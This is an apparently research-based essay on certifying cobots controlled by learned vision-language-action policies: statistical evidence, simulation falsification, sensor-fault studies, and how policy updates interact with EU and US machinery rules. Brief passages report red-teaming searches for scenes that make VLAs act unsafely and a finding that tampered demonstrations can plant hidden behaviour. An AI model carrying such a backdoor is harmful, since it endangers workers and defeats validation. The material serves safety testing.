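The entry for ADAR is "probably not" rather than "no" because Sonair describes its processing as deterministic, which a frozen neural network can also be. LUIS Technology's advertising is even less clear. It calls its product for vehicles and mobile machinery "the first safe AI camera" but describes the software as "safety ready", which is not a certified level. The camera-based detector from Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* project is still a prototype.

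NeuraSafe suggests that deep-learning detection of people can be certified at a low safety level. But none of these products clearly uses a neural network to recognise people within a PL d function, and most cobots would need PL d if they relied on such a network for separation monitoring.

### Evidence that could justify PL d

A developer could install the same frozen network at a thousand workbenches while a certified conventional system protected the people there. The network would record its decisions without controlling the arm. Workers could wear radio tags so that software could find most of the times when the network missed somebody in the zone. If the network made no dangerous misses, the trial would reach 3 million hours after 125 days of continuous running, or about a year and a half with one eight-hour shift a day, five days a week.

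The benches would have to differ in layout, lighting and task, because a thousand identical packing stations would mostly repeat the same situations. The developer should publish separate results for kneeling, partly hidden and gloved workers, and for different skin tones. A missed detection that lasted long enough for the arm to reach somebody would count as a failure even if nobody was hurt.

A lower target may be realistic sooner. In their risk assessment, Bermuth and colleagues rated contact with their slow arm at PL b, but required PL d against the arm leaving its workspace or moving too fast. If conventional safety functions covered the PL d risks, the network would have to cover only the PL b risk, which would reduce the trial to 300,000 hours. The integrator would have to justify that split for each application, which would be hard for a fast arm or a sharp tool.

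## What simulation testing and field experience can show

Even a 300,000-hour trial includes a rare situation only as often as it occurs by chance. In a simulator, an engineer can create that situation thousands of times without risking injury to anyone. Falsification is an automated search for situations in which a controller breaks a stated safety requirement. It works on any controller that runs in a simulator, including a neural network whose code nobody can check against a specification.

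### Turning a safety rule into a score

The engineer first writes the requirement as a formula over time, usually in signal temporal logic. Such formulas compare measured quantities with numbers and join the comparisons with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". *STeP* (2026), which uses the language to specify robot tasks, lists three operators for time: "always", "eventually" and "until". With *d* for the distance between hand and robot in metres and *v* for the robot's speed in metres per second, a simple rule for a cobot is

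always (if *d* < 0.5, then *v* < 0.25)

A program then gives each simulated run a robustness score, ρ, which is positive if the run keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it. The score of *v* < 0.25 is 0.25 − *v*. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "always" takes the lowest score over the whole run. "If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so the score of the rule is

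ρ = min over *t* of max(*d*(*t*) − 0.5, 0.25 − *v*(*t*))

In the two short traces below, the hand moves in the same way but the robot slows down later in trace B.

| Time | Hand distance | Speed in A | Score in A | Speed in B | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.90 m | 0.60 m/s | 0.40 | 0.60 m/s | 0.40 |
| 0.2 s | 0.60 m | 0.35 m/s | 0.10 | 0.45 m/s | 0.10 |
| 0.4 s | 0.45 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.05 | 0.40 m/s | −0.05 |
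| 0.6 s | 0.40 m | 0.15 m/s | 0.10 | 0.20 m/s | 0.05 |
| Whole run | | | **0.05** | | **−0.05** |

Trace A satisfies the rule, and trace B violates it at 0.4 seconds. A pass-or-fail check would find the same violation, but the score also ranks the runs that pass. A run with a score of 0.05 came closer to a violation than one with a score of 0.40, so an optimiser can try more runs like the first.

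The size of the score depends on the units. At 0.4 seconds in trace B, the robot is 0.15 metres per second too fast, but the score is only −0.05 because the hand is 5 centimetres inside the zone. If the engineer had recorded distance in centimetres, the score would be −0.15. The score's sign stays the same, but the search uses its size to choose what to try next, so it makes sense to divide each quantity by its typical range before computing the score.

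*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines the search as finding a starting state and an input signal that make the system violate the formula. A signal can take infinitely many shapes, so engineers often choose a few values at evenly spaced times and connect them with straight lines. A hand that moves through five points in space then takes 15 numbers to describe. The positions of objects and lamps add more, and the wording of the instruction can be a choice from a list. The search repeats four steps:

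1. The optimiser chooses values for the hand's movement, the objects, the lighting and the instruction.
2. The simulator runs the robot in that scene and records a trace.
3. A program computes the robustness score.
4. If the score is negative, the program saves the scene as a counterexample. Otherwise the optimiser uses the score to choose the next values.

All this requires a rule that a program can check. Rules about speed and distance are easy to check, but a program can check a rule against fetching the wrong fuse only if the simulator specifies the correct fuse for every instruction.

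### How the search chooses the next run

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the runs so far. The model predicts a score for each untried scene and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The optimiser then picks a scene where the score is likely to be low or the uncertainty is large. This suits slow simulators because it needs relatively few runs, but it becomes difficult with many variables.

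Adaptive stress testing builds a scene one step at a time. At each step, an algorithm picks a disturbance, such as a turn by a simulated person, and receives a reward for getting closer to a failure. It often uses tree search, which stores the sequences it has tried as a branching tree. The algorithm returns more often to branches that led to dangerous situations, but it also gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. Engineers have used adaptive stress testing on collision-avoidance systems for aircraft.

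### Virtual workers who look for trouble

Tom Huck and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology applied these ideas to industrial robot cells. *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (2020) introduced the approach, which uses adaptive stress testing to steer a virtual worker towards accidents. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021), Huck, Ledermann and Kröger tested it on six simulated cells, each with a deliberate safety flaw. People who had not worked on the method designed the cells.

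The virtual worker could combine six walking movements with six upper-body movements, giving 36 possible actions. Each sequence consisted of eight 200-millisecond actions, so there were about 2.8 trillion possible sequences. A separate check at every step determined whether the worker's arm could reach the robot, including around a fence. The search succeeded if it found a contact whose estimated force could exceed the limit in ISO/TS 15066. The researchers ran tree search and random search ten times per cell, simulating at most 320 sequences each time.

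| Planted flaw | Average length of tree search | Average length of random search | Searches that missed it (tree / random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot too close to an opening in a barrier | 16 sequences | 37 sequences | 0 / 0 |
| Sensor mat too narrow | 132 | 203 | 1 / 4 |
| Reduced speed still too high for a blow to the head | 83 | 116 | 0 / 1 |
| Robot stops too late behind a light curtain | 15 | 29 | 0 / 0 |
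| Scanner stops only one of two robots | 69 | 174 | 0 / 2 |
| Speed limit ignores a heavy workpiece | 25 | 71 | 0 / 0 |

Tree search was faster in every cell and missed the flaw in 1 of 60 searches, compared with 7 of 60 for random search. If the two methods were equally reliable, a gap that large in misses would arise by chance about one time in fifteen. Random search's success rate also suggests that most of the flaws were fairly easy to find. In its one miss, tree search kept returning to a collision that scored well but stayed below the force limit.

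A second study, *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021), examined what happens when a worker does steps in the wrong order. In the simulation, a worker carried parts to a robot while a driverless vehicle took finished ones away. The search varied the order of six worksteps, the walking speed and where the worker put the part down. Of 4,096 possible orders, 266 were physically feasible. The search first simulated the feasible orders at normal speed, starting with those closest to the correct order, and then varied speed and placement in the riskiest ones.

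With 500 simulation runs, this method found 34 hazardous orders on average, compared with 26.7 for random search. With 300 runs it found 16.9, no better than random search's 17.2, probably because the first stage then had only 180 runs, too few to try all 266 orders. A variant that picked orders with probability proportional to their risk did worse than random search in both cases. Nobody simulated every combination, so we don't know how many hazardous orders every method missed.

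The risk score in that study is zero whenever the robot moves below a chosen speed, typically 250 millimetres a second, so the search cannot find cases where a slow-moving sharp edge cuts someone. Injury data from pig tissue suggest that such cuts are possible at that speed.

*Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) simulates people more realistically but doesn't search for failures. The benchmark has eight tasks, such as handovers and joint lifting, with 8 to 15 motion-capture recordings of real people per task. Each recording starts from a slightly different position and orientation. When a person has to wait for the robot, the software varies the replay speed so that they shift about naturally. An early version of SARA shield can run between the learned policy and the simulated arm, so a developer can test the policy and shield together. However, the recorded people don't dodge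 the robot or grab for a falling part, so a policy that is safe next to them may not be safe next to somebody who does.

### Searching for failures in VLAs

Since 2025, researchers have also run failure searches on VLAs. In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) used a method close to Bayesian optimisation on the simple task of picking up one object. After each run, they retrained a small model to predict which object, position and orientation would make the VLA fail, then tried scenes that seemed likely to cause failure and differed from earlier ones. In searches of 200 scenes each, GR00T N1.6 failed in 65.3% of the scenes chosen this way, compared with 35.6% of scenes chosen at random. π0 failed in 73.7% and 54.0% respectively. Choosing scenes only for variety hardly helped, so nearly all the gain came from the predictions.

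The 65.3% reflects the search's deliberate selection of hard scenes. The 35.6% is a better guide for a buyer who wants to know how often GR00T would fail in this type of scene generally, but it also depends on how the researchers drew the random scenes.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, searched for scenes that make VLAs fail by varying 25 scene parameters at once, including object positions, camera angle, lighting and table colour. The three VLAs they tested succeeded in 96% to 98% of runs in the standard scenes, but the search found hundreds of scenes in which each of them sometimes failed. π0.5 succeeded in 38% of runs in a held-out set of these scenes. The search found a wider variety of scenes than random changes to the standard ones did. It kept the wording of the instruction fixed, but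 a related method, Q-DIG, searches for accurate instructions that still make a VLA fail.

That search was meant to collect training data, so it gave no credit for scenes in which the robot failed every time. A safety engineer would need to give those scenes credit, because a scene that always leads to a dangerous action is the most important one to find.

Both studies count failed tasks, which often hurt nobody. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for unsafe actions instead. They recorded where the gripper went in ordinary runs, placed one hazardous or fragile object in that region, and moved it towards the gripper's path until the robot hit or grasped it. Within ten adjustments, the unsafe action occurred in 64.9% to 95.5% of runs, depending on the VLA. OpenVLA had the lowest rate and the more capable π0.5 had the highest. A guard trained on the resulting data reduced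 the rate by up to 59.5%. The search shows convincingly that these VLAs don't avoid objects in their way. It doesn't estimate how often an object would be in the way, and none of its four hazard categories is contact with a person.

### Black and frozen camera images

Engineers can also simulate sensor faults. In *Blackout vs. Freeze* (September 2026), Suh, Han and colleagues replaced one camera's image with a black frame or kept repeating an old one. They tested π0.5 and GR00T, each with a wrist camera and a scene camera. The table shows results for π0.5 in 150 simulated runs per condition. The fault began at the start of the run, and the policy still received the arm's current position.

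| Camera fault | Task success | Moved another object more than 2 cm | Force above 100 N for five steps | Exceeded a joint's speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 39.3% | 36.7% | 85.3% |

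A frozen image was far more dangerous than a black one, although both ruined the task. Five steps last a quarter of a second, so the high forces were sustained pushes rather than brief knocks. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, however, black images caused more drops than frozen ones. Information about the arm's own position also had a large effect on drops. With a black wrist image, GR00T dropped the object in 42.7% of runs without that information and 6.7% with it.

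When the wrist image froze, the commands stayed almost normal for the first 20 steps, or one second, but bore little relation to normal commands after 2.5 seconds. Conventional software can detect a frozen image well within a second, for instance by noticing that a frame counter has stopped, and then stop the arm. This seems a better remedy than retraining. Suh and colleagues' training with black images raised the success rate with a frozen scene camera from 2.7% to 53.0%, but it increased unwanted contact in some conditions. Replacing a black scene image with average image data nearly tripled π0.5's success rate, to 64.7%, but doubled how often it disturbed other objects.

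The researchers then repeated the test with π0.5 on a real WidowX arm, with ten trials per condition. The arm succeeded in all ten trials with no fault, nine with a black scene image, five with a frozen one, and none with either wrist fault. Two of the nine successes with a black scene image included contact with something other than the target. As in simulation, wrist faults were worse for the task. But frozen images did not consistently bring the real arm closer to its joint limits, as they had in simulation, so the joint figures in particular need checking on real hardware.

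### What it means when a search finds nothing

A counterexample is useful no matter how the search found it. An engineer can replay it, check whether it could happen in the real cell and, if so, move the fence or lower the speed. Huck and colleagues leave that check to a person because some simulated accidents are unrealistic.

A search that finds no violations is much harder to interpret. If 10,000 scenes drawn at random produce no violation, the true violation rate for scenes drawn the same way is probably below 0.03%. This calculation does not apply to an optimiser, because it chooses each scene based on earlier ones and may have tested only a narrow range of harmless scenes.

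If a search finds no failures, the engineer still needs a coverage argument, a reason to believe that the untested scenes are safe too. Suppose the score changes by at most *L* when the scene changes by one unit, and no scene is further than δ from a tested one. If every tested score is above *L*δ, every scene in the range is safe in the simulator. But testing every combination of ten values for each of the 15 numbers that describe a scene takes 10¹⁵ runs. A reliable *L* is also hard to find for a learned policy, because a slight change in the image may send the arm round the other side of a bottle.

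*Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) proposes a less demanding argument in two layers. A simplified formal model first finds sequences of events that lead to an unsafe state, and a detailed simulation then examines those sequences. The first layer can be exhaustive, but only for events that someone has put into the model. Listing those events is realistic for a taught program with six worksteps. A VLA that retries, picks up the wrong part or approaches from a new side has far more possible events, and listing them is difficult for the original reason that the robot has no fixed program.

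Randomness in the policy adds to the problem. A diffusion policy can act differently in two identical scenes, but Huck and colleagues assume that the robot always responds in the same way to the same human behaviour, on the grounds that industrial robots are usually pre-programmed. Zhao and colleagues ran each scene four times. If a policy does something dangerous in 5% of runs of a scene, there is an 81% chance that it will not happen in any of the four.

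### Simulated forces, simulated people and the missing safety layer

Simulated contact forces may be badly wrong. With the hand stiffness in ISO/TS 15066 and an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms, a blow to a trapped hand lasts about 24 milliseconds. A benchmark that records force every 50 milliseconds can miss it entirely, and SafeVLA-Bench's simulator also smooths out short impacts. Huck and colleagues calculated forces for the six cells with the formula in ISO/TS 15066. That formula gives only about half the real force for a UR10e descending close to its base, so a search that relies on it could pass a dangerous cell as safe.

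An engineer can allow for a known simulation error by setting a larger safety margin. If simulated forces may be up to 30% too low, a limit of 140 newtons on the real hand means a limit of 98 newtons in the simulator. But someone has to measure the error first, preferably on a worn robot arm as well as a new one. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) presents RoboStress, a benchmark that adds friction, joint slack and similar faults to a simulated arm.

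Simulated people are probably the weaker part of the simulation. In Huck and colleagues' study of worksteps, the worker always walked the same path. Their adversarial worker acted for only 1.6 seconds per run. Neither worker got tired or learned to trust the robot over several weeks. A better body model would make the force estimates more accurate, but it wouldn't show how people behave after working beside a robot for a month without being hit.

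Simulation results also depend on whether the simulation includes the robot's safety functions. Huck and colleagues tested whole cells, including the scanners and speed limits, and planted most of their flaws in those protections. None of the VLA searches above includes a model of a certified safety layer. π0.5 exceeds a joint's speed limit in 85.3% of runs with a frozen scene image, but a real cobot's safety functions should prevent or stop most of these movements. The figure therefore measures how often the safety layer would have to act, not how often people would be injured.

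Testing the policy alone is useful because it shows how often the safety layer would have to act. Testing the policy and the layer together can reveal a scanner zone that is too small, a wrong payload setting, or a policy that behaves oddly after a stop. An integrator who wants to use simulation in a risk assessment needs the combined test because the simulation has to support a claim about the whole application.

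### Injuries, near misses and one lawsuit

Field experience includes behaviour that simulators leave out. Suh and colleagues cite an analysis of 303 incidents between people and robots, in which unexpected activation accounted for over 60%. They also cite a study of severe injury reports to the US workplace safety agency, which included finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. These figures cover workplace robots in general, and until recently nearly all of those followed programmed paths. The figures are good evidence of the injuries robots can cause, but not of whether learned control makes accidents more or less likely.

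In the best-known legal claim about an AI-controlled robot, Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He also alleges that impact tests on the F.02 model produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025).

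It also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Robotics and Automation News gives the depth as three-quarters of an inch, while the news aggregator Allmind gives a quarter of an inch. Aigazine, a minor outlet, reports a further allegation that early prototypes moved erratically near employees and almost hit one in the head. According to Allmind, Figure AI denies the claims and attributes the dismissal to poor performance.

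OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025) lists the case in a public monitor of AI incidents, but its AI-written summary adds no independent evidence. The press accounts also don't establish whether a learned policy was moving the robot when it struck the refrigerator. Even if every allegation is true, the case is mainly about the robot's force and the company's response to warnings, because a programmed robot of the same strength could have done the same damage.

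None of these accounts describes a cobot injuring someone while running a learned policy. This is weak evidence of safety, because few such cobots work beside people yet, and an injury report that identifies the robot but not its software would not show that a learned policy was involved. If 1,000 such cobots each worked 2,000 hours in a year without an injury, the injury rate could still be as high as 1.5 per million hours.

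Near misses would provide information much sooner. If a cobot stored the camera images, commands and joint positions from the ten seconds before each protective stop, engineers could rebuild those situations in the simulator and start their searches from them. The records would also show how often each kind of situation occurs, which engineers cannot learn from a search.

### How to test the simulator

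Repeating Huck and colleagues' experiment with real cells and a learned policy would be the most direct way to test how far simulation evidence can be trusted. One team would plant flaws in the cells, such as a narrow scanner zone, a false payload or a steel crate that traps a hand. A second team, unaware of the flaws, would model each cell and its safety layer, run the search, and record the worst contact it expects, including its location and force. Both teams would then recreate the contacts on the real arm with an instrumented dummy hand.

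The most important results would be the share of planted flaws that the search missed and how far the real forces exceeded the predicted ones. If the search found all the flaws in 60 cells, its miss rate for such flaws would probably be below 5%. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 cells. An assessor could then treat a search that found nothing as evidence against those kinds of flaw, with a measured margin for the forces. If the search found the flaws in the simulator but the real arm behaved differently, as the WidowX's joints did, engineers should keep using simulation to find hazards but stop citing it as evidence that none are left.

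## Whether certification survives a model update

A simulator search or a force measurement tests one version of a policy. An integrator who installs a new version has to work out which of the old evidence still holds.

The robot maker's certificate covers the arm and its safety functions. A new policy does not affect that certificate as long as the policy runs outside the safety layer. It is more likely to affect the integrator's declaration, because that covers the finished application, including the task program and the workpieces. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 has a chapter on validating guards, protective devices, the settings of the safety functions and the limits for contact with the body.

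For the housing task, the integrator validated one cell, in which a particular arm and gripper moved plastic housings across a particular bench, and recorded stopping distances and a force reading at the fixture. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from the German accident insurers, lets an integrator measure only a few selected contact situations if the application design and path planning are well prepared. The integrator chose those situations by predicting where the learned policy would move the arm, and an update to the policy can make that prediction wrong.

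### Four kinds of update

| Update | Safety function | Setting of the safety layer | Assumptions of the risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on more data for the same task | Unchanged | Unchanged | Paths, speeds and grasps may shift |
| Fine-tuning for a new part | Unchanged | Payload, and perhaps the force or speed limit | The workpiece changes, and the handling of old parts may too |
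| New base model | Unchanged | Usually unchanged | Many may change at once |
| Learning during operation | Unchanged | Unchanged | They may change at any time |

The second column assumes that no safety function uses the policy's output. If one does, every update changes a safety function.

Retraining a policy can introduce new hazards even when the robot's job stays the same, because the policy copies its demonstrators. If the new demonstrators worked faster or put the housing down from the other side, the robot will tend to do so too.

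Introducing a new part requires reviewing the risk assessment, whether the robot is fine-tuned or given a new taught program. Unlike adding a taught program, which leaves the old one intact, fine-tuning can also change how the robot handles parts it was already trained on.

A new base model may recognise more objects, follow instructions that the old one failed to follow, and return longer action chunks, so the arm moves for longer based on an old image. A more capable model is not always safer. Chen and colleagues found that VLAs completed more of the dangerous tasks as they got better at the safe ones.

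Learning during operation is the hardest kind of update to certify because there is no fixed version to validate. A simpler approach is to collect data at the bench, train elsewhere and install the result as a numbered version, so that continuous learning becomes ordinary retraining.

### How fine-tuning changes a robot's behaviour

*MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark that checks robot manipulation against written safety specifications, measured three VLAs before and after fine-tuning on demonstrations with safety labels.

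| Policy | Runs with a violation, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 22.3% | 17.5% |
| π0 | 16.7% | 23.8% |
| SmolVLA | 16.8% | 37.3% |

Fine-tuning made two of the three policies violate the specifications more often, even though the data were meant to make them safer. Before fine-tuning, the policies often did nothing and so broke few rules. In runs where the robot engaged with the task, violations fell for all three. But for someone working beside the robot, violations per hour matter more than violations per serious attempt. The increase would probably be smaller between two versions that both already work, since these policies completed almost no tasks safely at the start.

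Fine-tuning can also erase skills. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), a policy learned a set of new tasks with 93% success, but its success on earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6%, and on six of them to zero. Mixing in recordings of the robot's own earlier behaviour reduced this drop. In another test, fine-tuning on 30 demonstrations of picking up a green cube made a policy rely more on the image and less on the words. An integrator who protects against misuse by allowing only a few fixed instructions is counting on the robot to follow them, so fine-tuning could undo that protection.

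The usual training measures may not reveal any of this. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes experiments with OpenVLA on a Universal Robots UR5. During fine-tuning, the training error fell to nearly zero and the accuracy of the predicted actions reached 100%. Yet the new version's outputs depended little on what the image showed, and they differed markedly from the old version's on images the researchers had already checked. The researchers had not set aside validation data, a basic precaution that would have exposed the problem sooner.

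Updates can improve safety, as when *SafeVLA-Bench*'s preference training raised π0.5's share of safe runs. *VLA-Forget* (2026) removes a particular unsafe response from a trained VLA and keeps most of its other skills, but stronger settings suppressed the response only slightly better and noticeably damaged those skills. Learned refusals may not survive later fine-tuning. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found such a loss in a related kind of model. Training data also need protection because, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a small share of tampered demonstrations can plant a hidden behaviour without changing performance on normal tasks.

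None of these experiments measured contact with a person, but they show that an update can change a robot's behavior in ways its developers did not intend. That is reason enough not to assume that a new version will behave like the old one.

### What an unchanged safety layer still covers

Supporters of the containment view answer that the certificate stands because the update does not change the safety layer. An inspector can check this in a minute by comparing checksums. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, recommends this comparison.

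Contact-force measurements can remain valid after a model update. Under the DGUV guidance, integrators taking these measurements may not rely on any limit that is not a safety function. They must switch such limits off or assume the highest force, speed and range the robot could reach. The results therefore do not depend on how gently the policy usually moves, and a measurement taken at the certified limits remains valid for a rougher policy that makes contact at the same place, in the same posture and with the same load. Stopping distances can also remain valid. According to Universal Robots' *Risk Assessment*, an integrator who sets a limit on stopping time or stopping distance needs no periodic stopping tests, because the controller monitors the limit continuously.

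The answer fails when the new policy changes the place, the posture or the object:

- The old version picked up only housings. The new one also picks up the deburring knife beside the tray, and a sharp edge requires a much lower speed than a blunt part wherever a hand can be trapped.
- The old version held a long part in the middle, while the new one holds it by the end. If the arm swings round its base with the gripper 80 centimetres out and moving at 250 millimetres a second, the tip of a part that sticks out another 50 centimetres moves at 406. Each kilogram at the tip carries 2.6 times as much energy as one at the gripper.
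- The new version lowers housings beside a metal post where nobody measured the force, and a hand could be caught between the two.

No safety setting changes in any of these cases, so the checksum stays the same. An integrator who had assumed that a sharp edge, a long part and a possible trap could occur anywhere on the bench could accept all three updates, but the robot would have run slowly from the start.

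OSHA's manual advises a separate risk assessment for each robot application in a plant, even when the equipment is identical, because the path, posture and possibly the tool can differ. By the same reasoning, a policy update may call for a new assessment, since it can change how an arm moves as much as assigning it to a different application would.

### When an update makes somebody the manufacturer

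The legal test in Europe is whether the update is a "substantial modification". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, defines this as a physical or digital change to a machine already on the market or in use that meets all of these conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
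3. It requires either new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Anyone who carries out a substantial modification in the course of their work takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, including the technical documentation, conformity assessment, declaration and CE marking.

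The third condition narrows the test. If a robot starts picking up knives under the new policy and the integrator has to add a scanner and connect it to the safety controller, the update is a substantial modification. If a fixed cover over the knife rack is enough, it is not a substantial modification, even though the hazard is just as serious. Lowering an existing speed limit probably doesn't count as adding a protective device. The Commission's 2021 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*, would have covered more updates because its test was whether the change affected compliance with the essential safety requirements.

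The rule is stricter for importers and distributors, who count as manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that *might* affect compliance. A dealer who loads a newer model onto robots already on the market therefore needs to be more careful than a factory that does the same.

When a model vendor sends an update over the network and a factory technician accepts it, it is less clear who carries out the update. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, when several parties modify a complex machine, each may be responsible for its own part, and separating their responsibilities can be difficult. A contract should settle who is responsible for what before the first update arrives.

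The engineering supplier item refers companies that want help now to a seven-step plan from a German accident insurer. The plan dates from before the new Regulation applies, so its answer on software updates is only a guide.

An update that is not a substantial modification can still create duties for the factory. DGUV lists program and part changes among the reasons contact forces may no longer match the recorded values, and it calls for new measurements after a program change. German law also requires a risk assessment of the workplace itself.

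### What US practice requires

The United States has no equivalent of the CE marking for machines, and employers are responsible for a safe workplace. OSHA's manual, which still follows the 2012 US robot standard, tells them to keep the risk assessment and review it if anything about the robot application changes. Periodic validation should cover the safety settings, the sensors and, for force-limited robots, the results of contact tests.

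The newer US standard adds a part for companies that use robots. The Robot Report gives its approval date as 7 October 2025, and Robotics and Automation News explains that risk often comes from how people use, reconfigure or maintain a robot over time. A related US standard for mobile robots, published by ANSI (2026), also names "management of change" for both the application and its surroundings. Updating a robot's learned policy is a change of this kind, and a factory could manage updates to a fixed cobot the same way without waiting for a rule that requires it.

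### A procedure for checking updates

A practical approach is to validate a set of declared limits once and then check that each new version stays within them. Repeating the whole validation after every update would be safe but less practical, because it would remove most of the reason for using a policy that improves.

1. The integrator declares the limits: the highest speed in each zone, the space the gripper and elbow may enter, the permitted tools, the permitted objects with their greatest weight and sharpest edge, and the places where a hand could be trapped. Safety functions should enforce as many of these as possible.
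2. The integrator gives the complete system a version number. This covers the network's weights, the image processing, the chunk length, the list of instructions and the camera position, because a change in any of them can alter the motion.
3. Software feeds the same recorded images to the old and new versions and flags large differences in their action chunks. This is cheap and would probably have caught the problem with OpenVLA on the UR5. But it tests only one chunk at a time, and small differences can add up to a new path.
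4. Both versions then run whole tasks, first in simulation and then on the real arm with nobody in reach. The scenes include missed grasps, shifted trays and forbidden objects. A program compares every recorded position, speed and grasp with the declared limits.
5. If the new version stays inside the limits, the integrator records the result and keeps the old force measurements. If it exceeds one, the integrator rejects it, blocks the new behaviour with a safety function, or revises the risk assessment and measures the forces at the new place.
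6. The new version runs at one bench first. If protective stops become more frequent, staff return to the previous version.

Going back to the old model version is safe only if the bench has not changed since the update. If someone has moved the fixture, for example, the old version also needs a check.

The EU Machinery Regulation already requires some of the record-keeping. A machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely, collect evidence of changes to installed software, and keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. A policy outside the safety layer may not count as safety software, but logging it in the same way takes little extra work. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the Regulation also prohibits the control system from causing actions outside the machine's "defined task and movement space". This restriction is close to the declared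 limits above and would apply to a policy that learns during operation, even if the policy performs no safety function.

### How much 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the new version completes 300 tasks without exceeding a limit, which takes five hours at 60 tasks an hour. As with the failure-free hours for a person detector, dividing three by the number of tasks gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence, which is 3/300, or 1% of tasks.

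The robot could therefore still exceed a limit about every 100 minutes, which is 600,000 times the rate of dangerous failures that performance level d allows. The two rates are not directly comparable, because leaving a declared zone is seldom as serious as the failure of a safety function. Even so, the gap is far too large for the test to replace a safety function.

The test is still good at finding large changes. If the update makes the robot leave its zone in 5% of tasks, 300 runs will almost certainly reveal it. If the rate is 0.1%, there is a 74% chance that 300 runs will miss it. Frequent updates increase the chance that a faulty version will eventually pass. If a factory installed a new version every month and each one exceeded a limit in 1% of tasks, each would have about a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passed within a year would be 46%.

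The 1% bound also applies only if the test scenes resemble normal work, so deliberately difficult scenes need a separate set of runs.

### Plans that a regulator approves in advance

Medical regulators have faced the same difficulty for longer. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) calls the question of whether to authorise only the version a regulator examined or an algorithm that may go on changing "the update problem". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses it with a predetermined change control plan. According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), the agency published draft guidance in April 2023 and final guidance in December 2024. The maker describes the planned changes and the method for making them. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker may make those changes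 as long as it follows the method and the device still meets preset specifications. Permitted changes include new kinds of input, retraining, a revised network architecture and slight adaptations of the intended use.

A plan for a cobot might allow retraining on the same parts and fine-tuning for new blunt parts under 500 grams, but exclude new tools. It should also require developers to keep test data out of training. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA's guidance calls for this kind of sequestered data. Robot developers are strongly tempted to train on the scenes in which the last version failed, because these make excellent training examples. If they also use those scenes to approve the next version, the test will get easier with every update.

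*Beyond P-Values* (2026) objects that the medical guidance does not specify how makers should quantify safety over time. A robot plan would have the same weakness unless it stated its limits in newtons, metres per second and kilograms. Measurable limits are easier to state for a robot arm than for a diagnosis.

Machinery law has only a partial equivalent. A change that the manufacturer foresaw or planned is not a substantial modification, and the Regulation's definition of a machine's lifetime includes digital modifications that the manufacturer foresaw. An integrator can therefore include a plan for policy updates in the technical documentation. But the Regulation has no procedure for an authority to approve such a plan, and its definition of a substantial modification leaves open how specific the plan must be. "We may install a better model" is probably too vague, while a list of permitted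 parts, zones and speeds with a test for each seems defensible. Most cobot cells don't have to be examined by an outside body, so only the integrator would judge the plan.

The radiology paper cites the AI Act as the European law on continual learning in high-risk applications. That law now leaves machinery mostly to the Machinery Regulation, so an official counterpart to the FDA's plans for machinery would most likely have to come through the planned delegated acts.

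### A blind test of the procedure

An experiment could show whether an integrator can safely skip most of the revalidation. One team would prepare a series of updates for a working cell. Most would be ordinary retraining, but some would contain a planted change, such as a preference for holding parts by the sharp end, a put-down point beside a metal post, or a tendency to ignore the instruction. A second team would apply the update procedure without knowing which updates contained planted changes. A third would fully revalidate the cell after every update, with new force measurements and a new risk assessment.

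The most important result is the number of updates that passed the procedure but failed the full revalidation. If the procedure caught all of 30 harmful updates, it might still miss up to one in ten such updates. Even a single miss would be useful, because it would reveal a limit the integrator had forgotten to declare. The number of harmless updates the procedure rejected would show whether it saves any work.

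The authorities need to decide the legal question. The Commission could settle most of it by adding one worked example to its guide: a factory installs a new learned policy under a written plan, the safety settings stay the same, and the robot begins to handle a sharper part.
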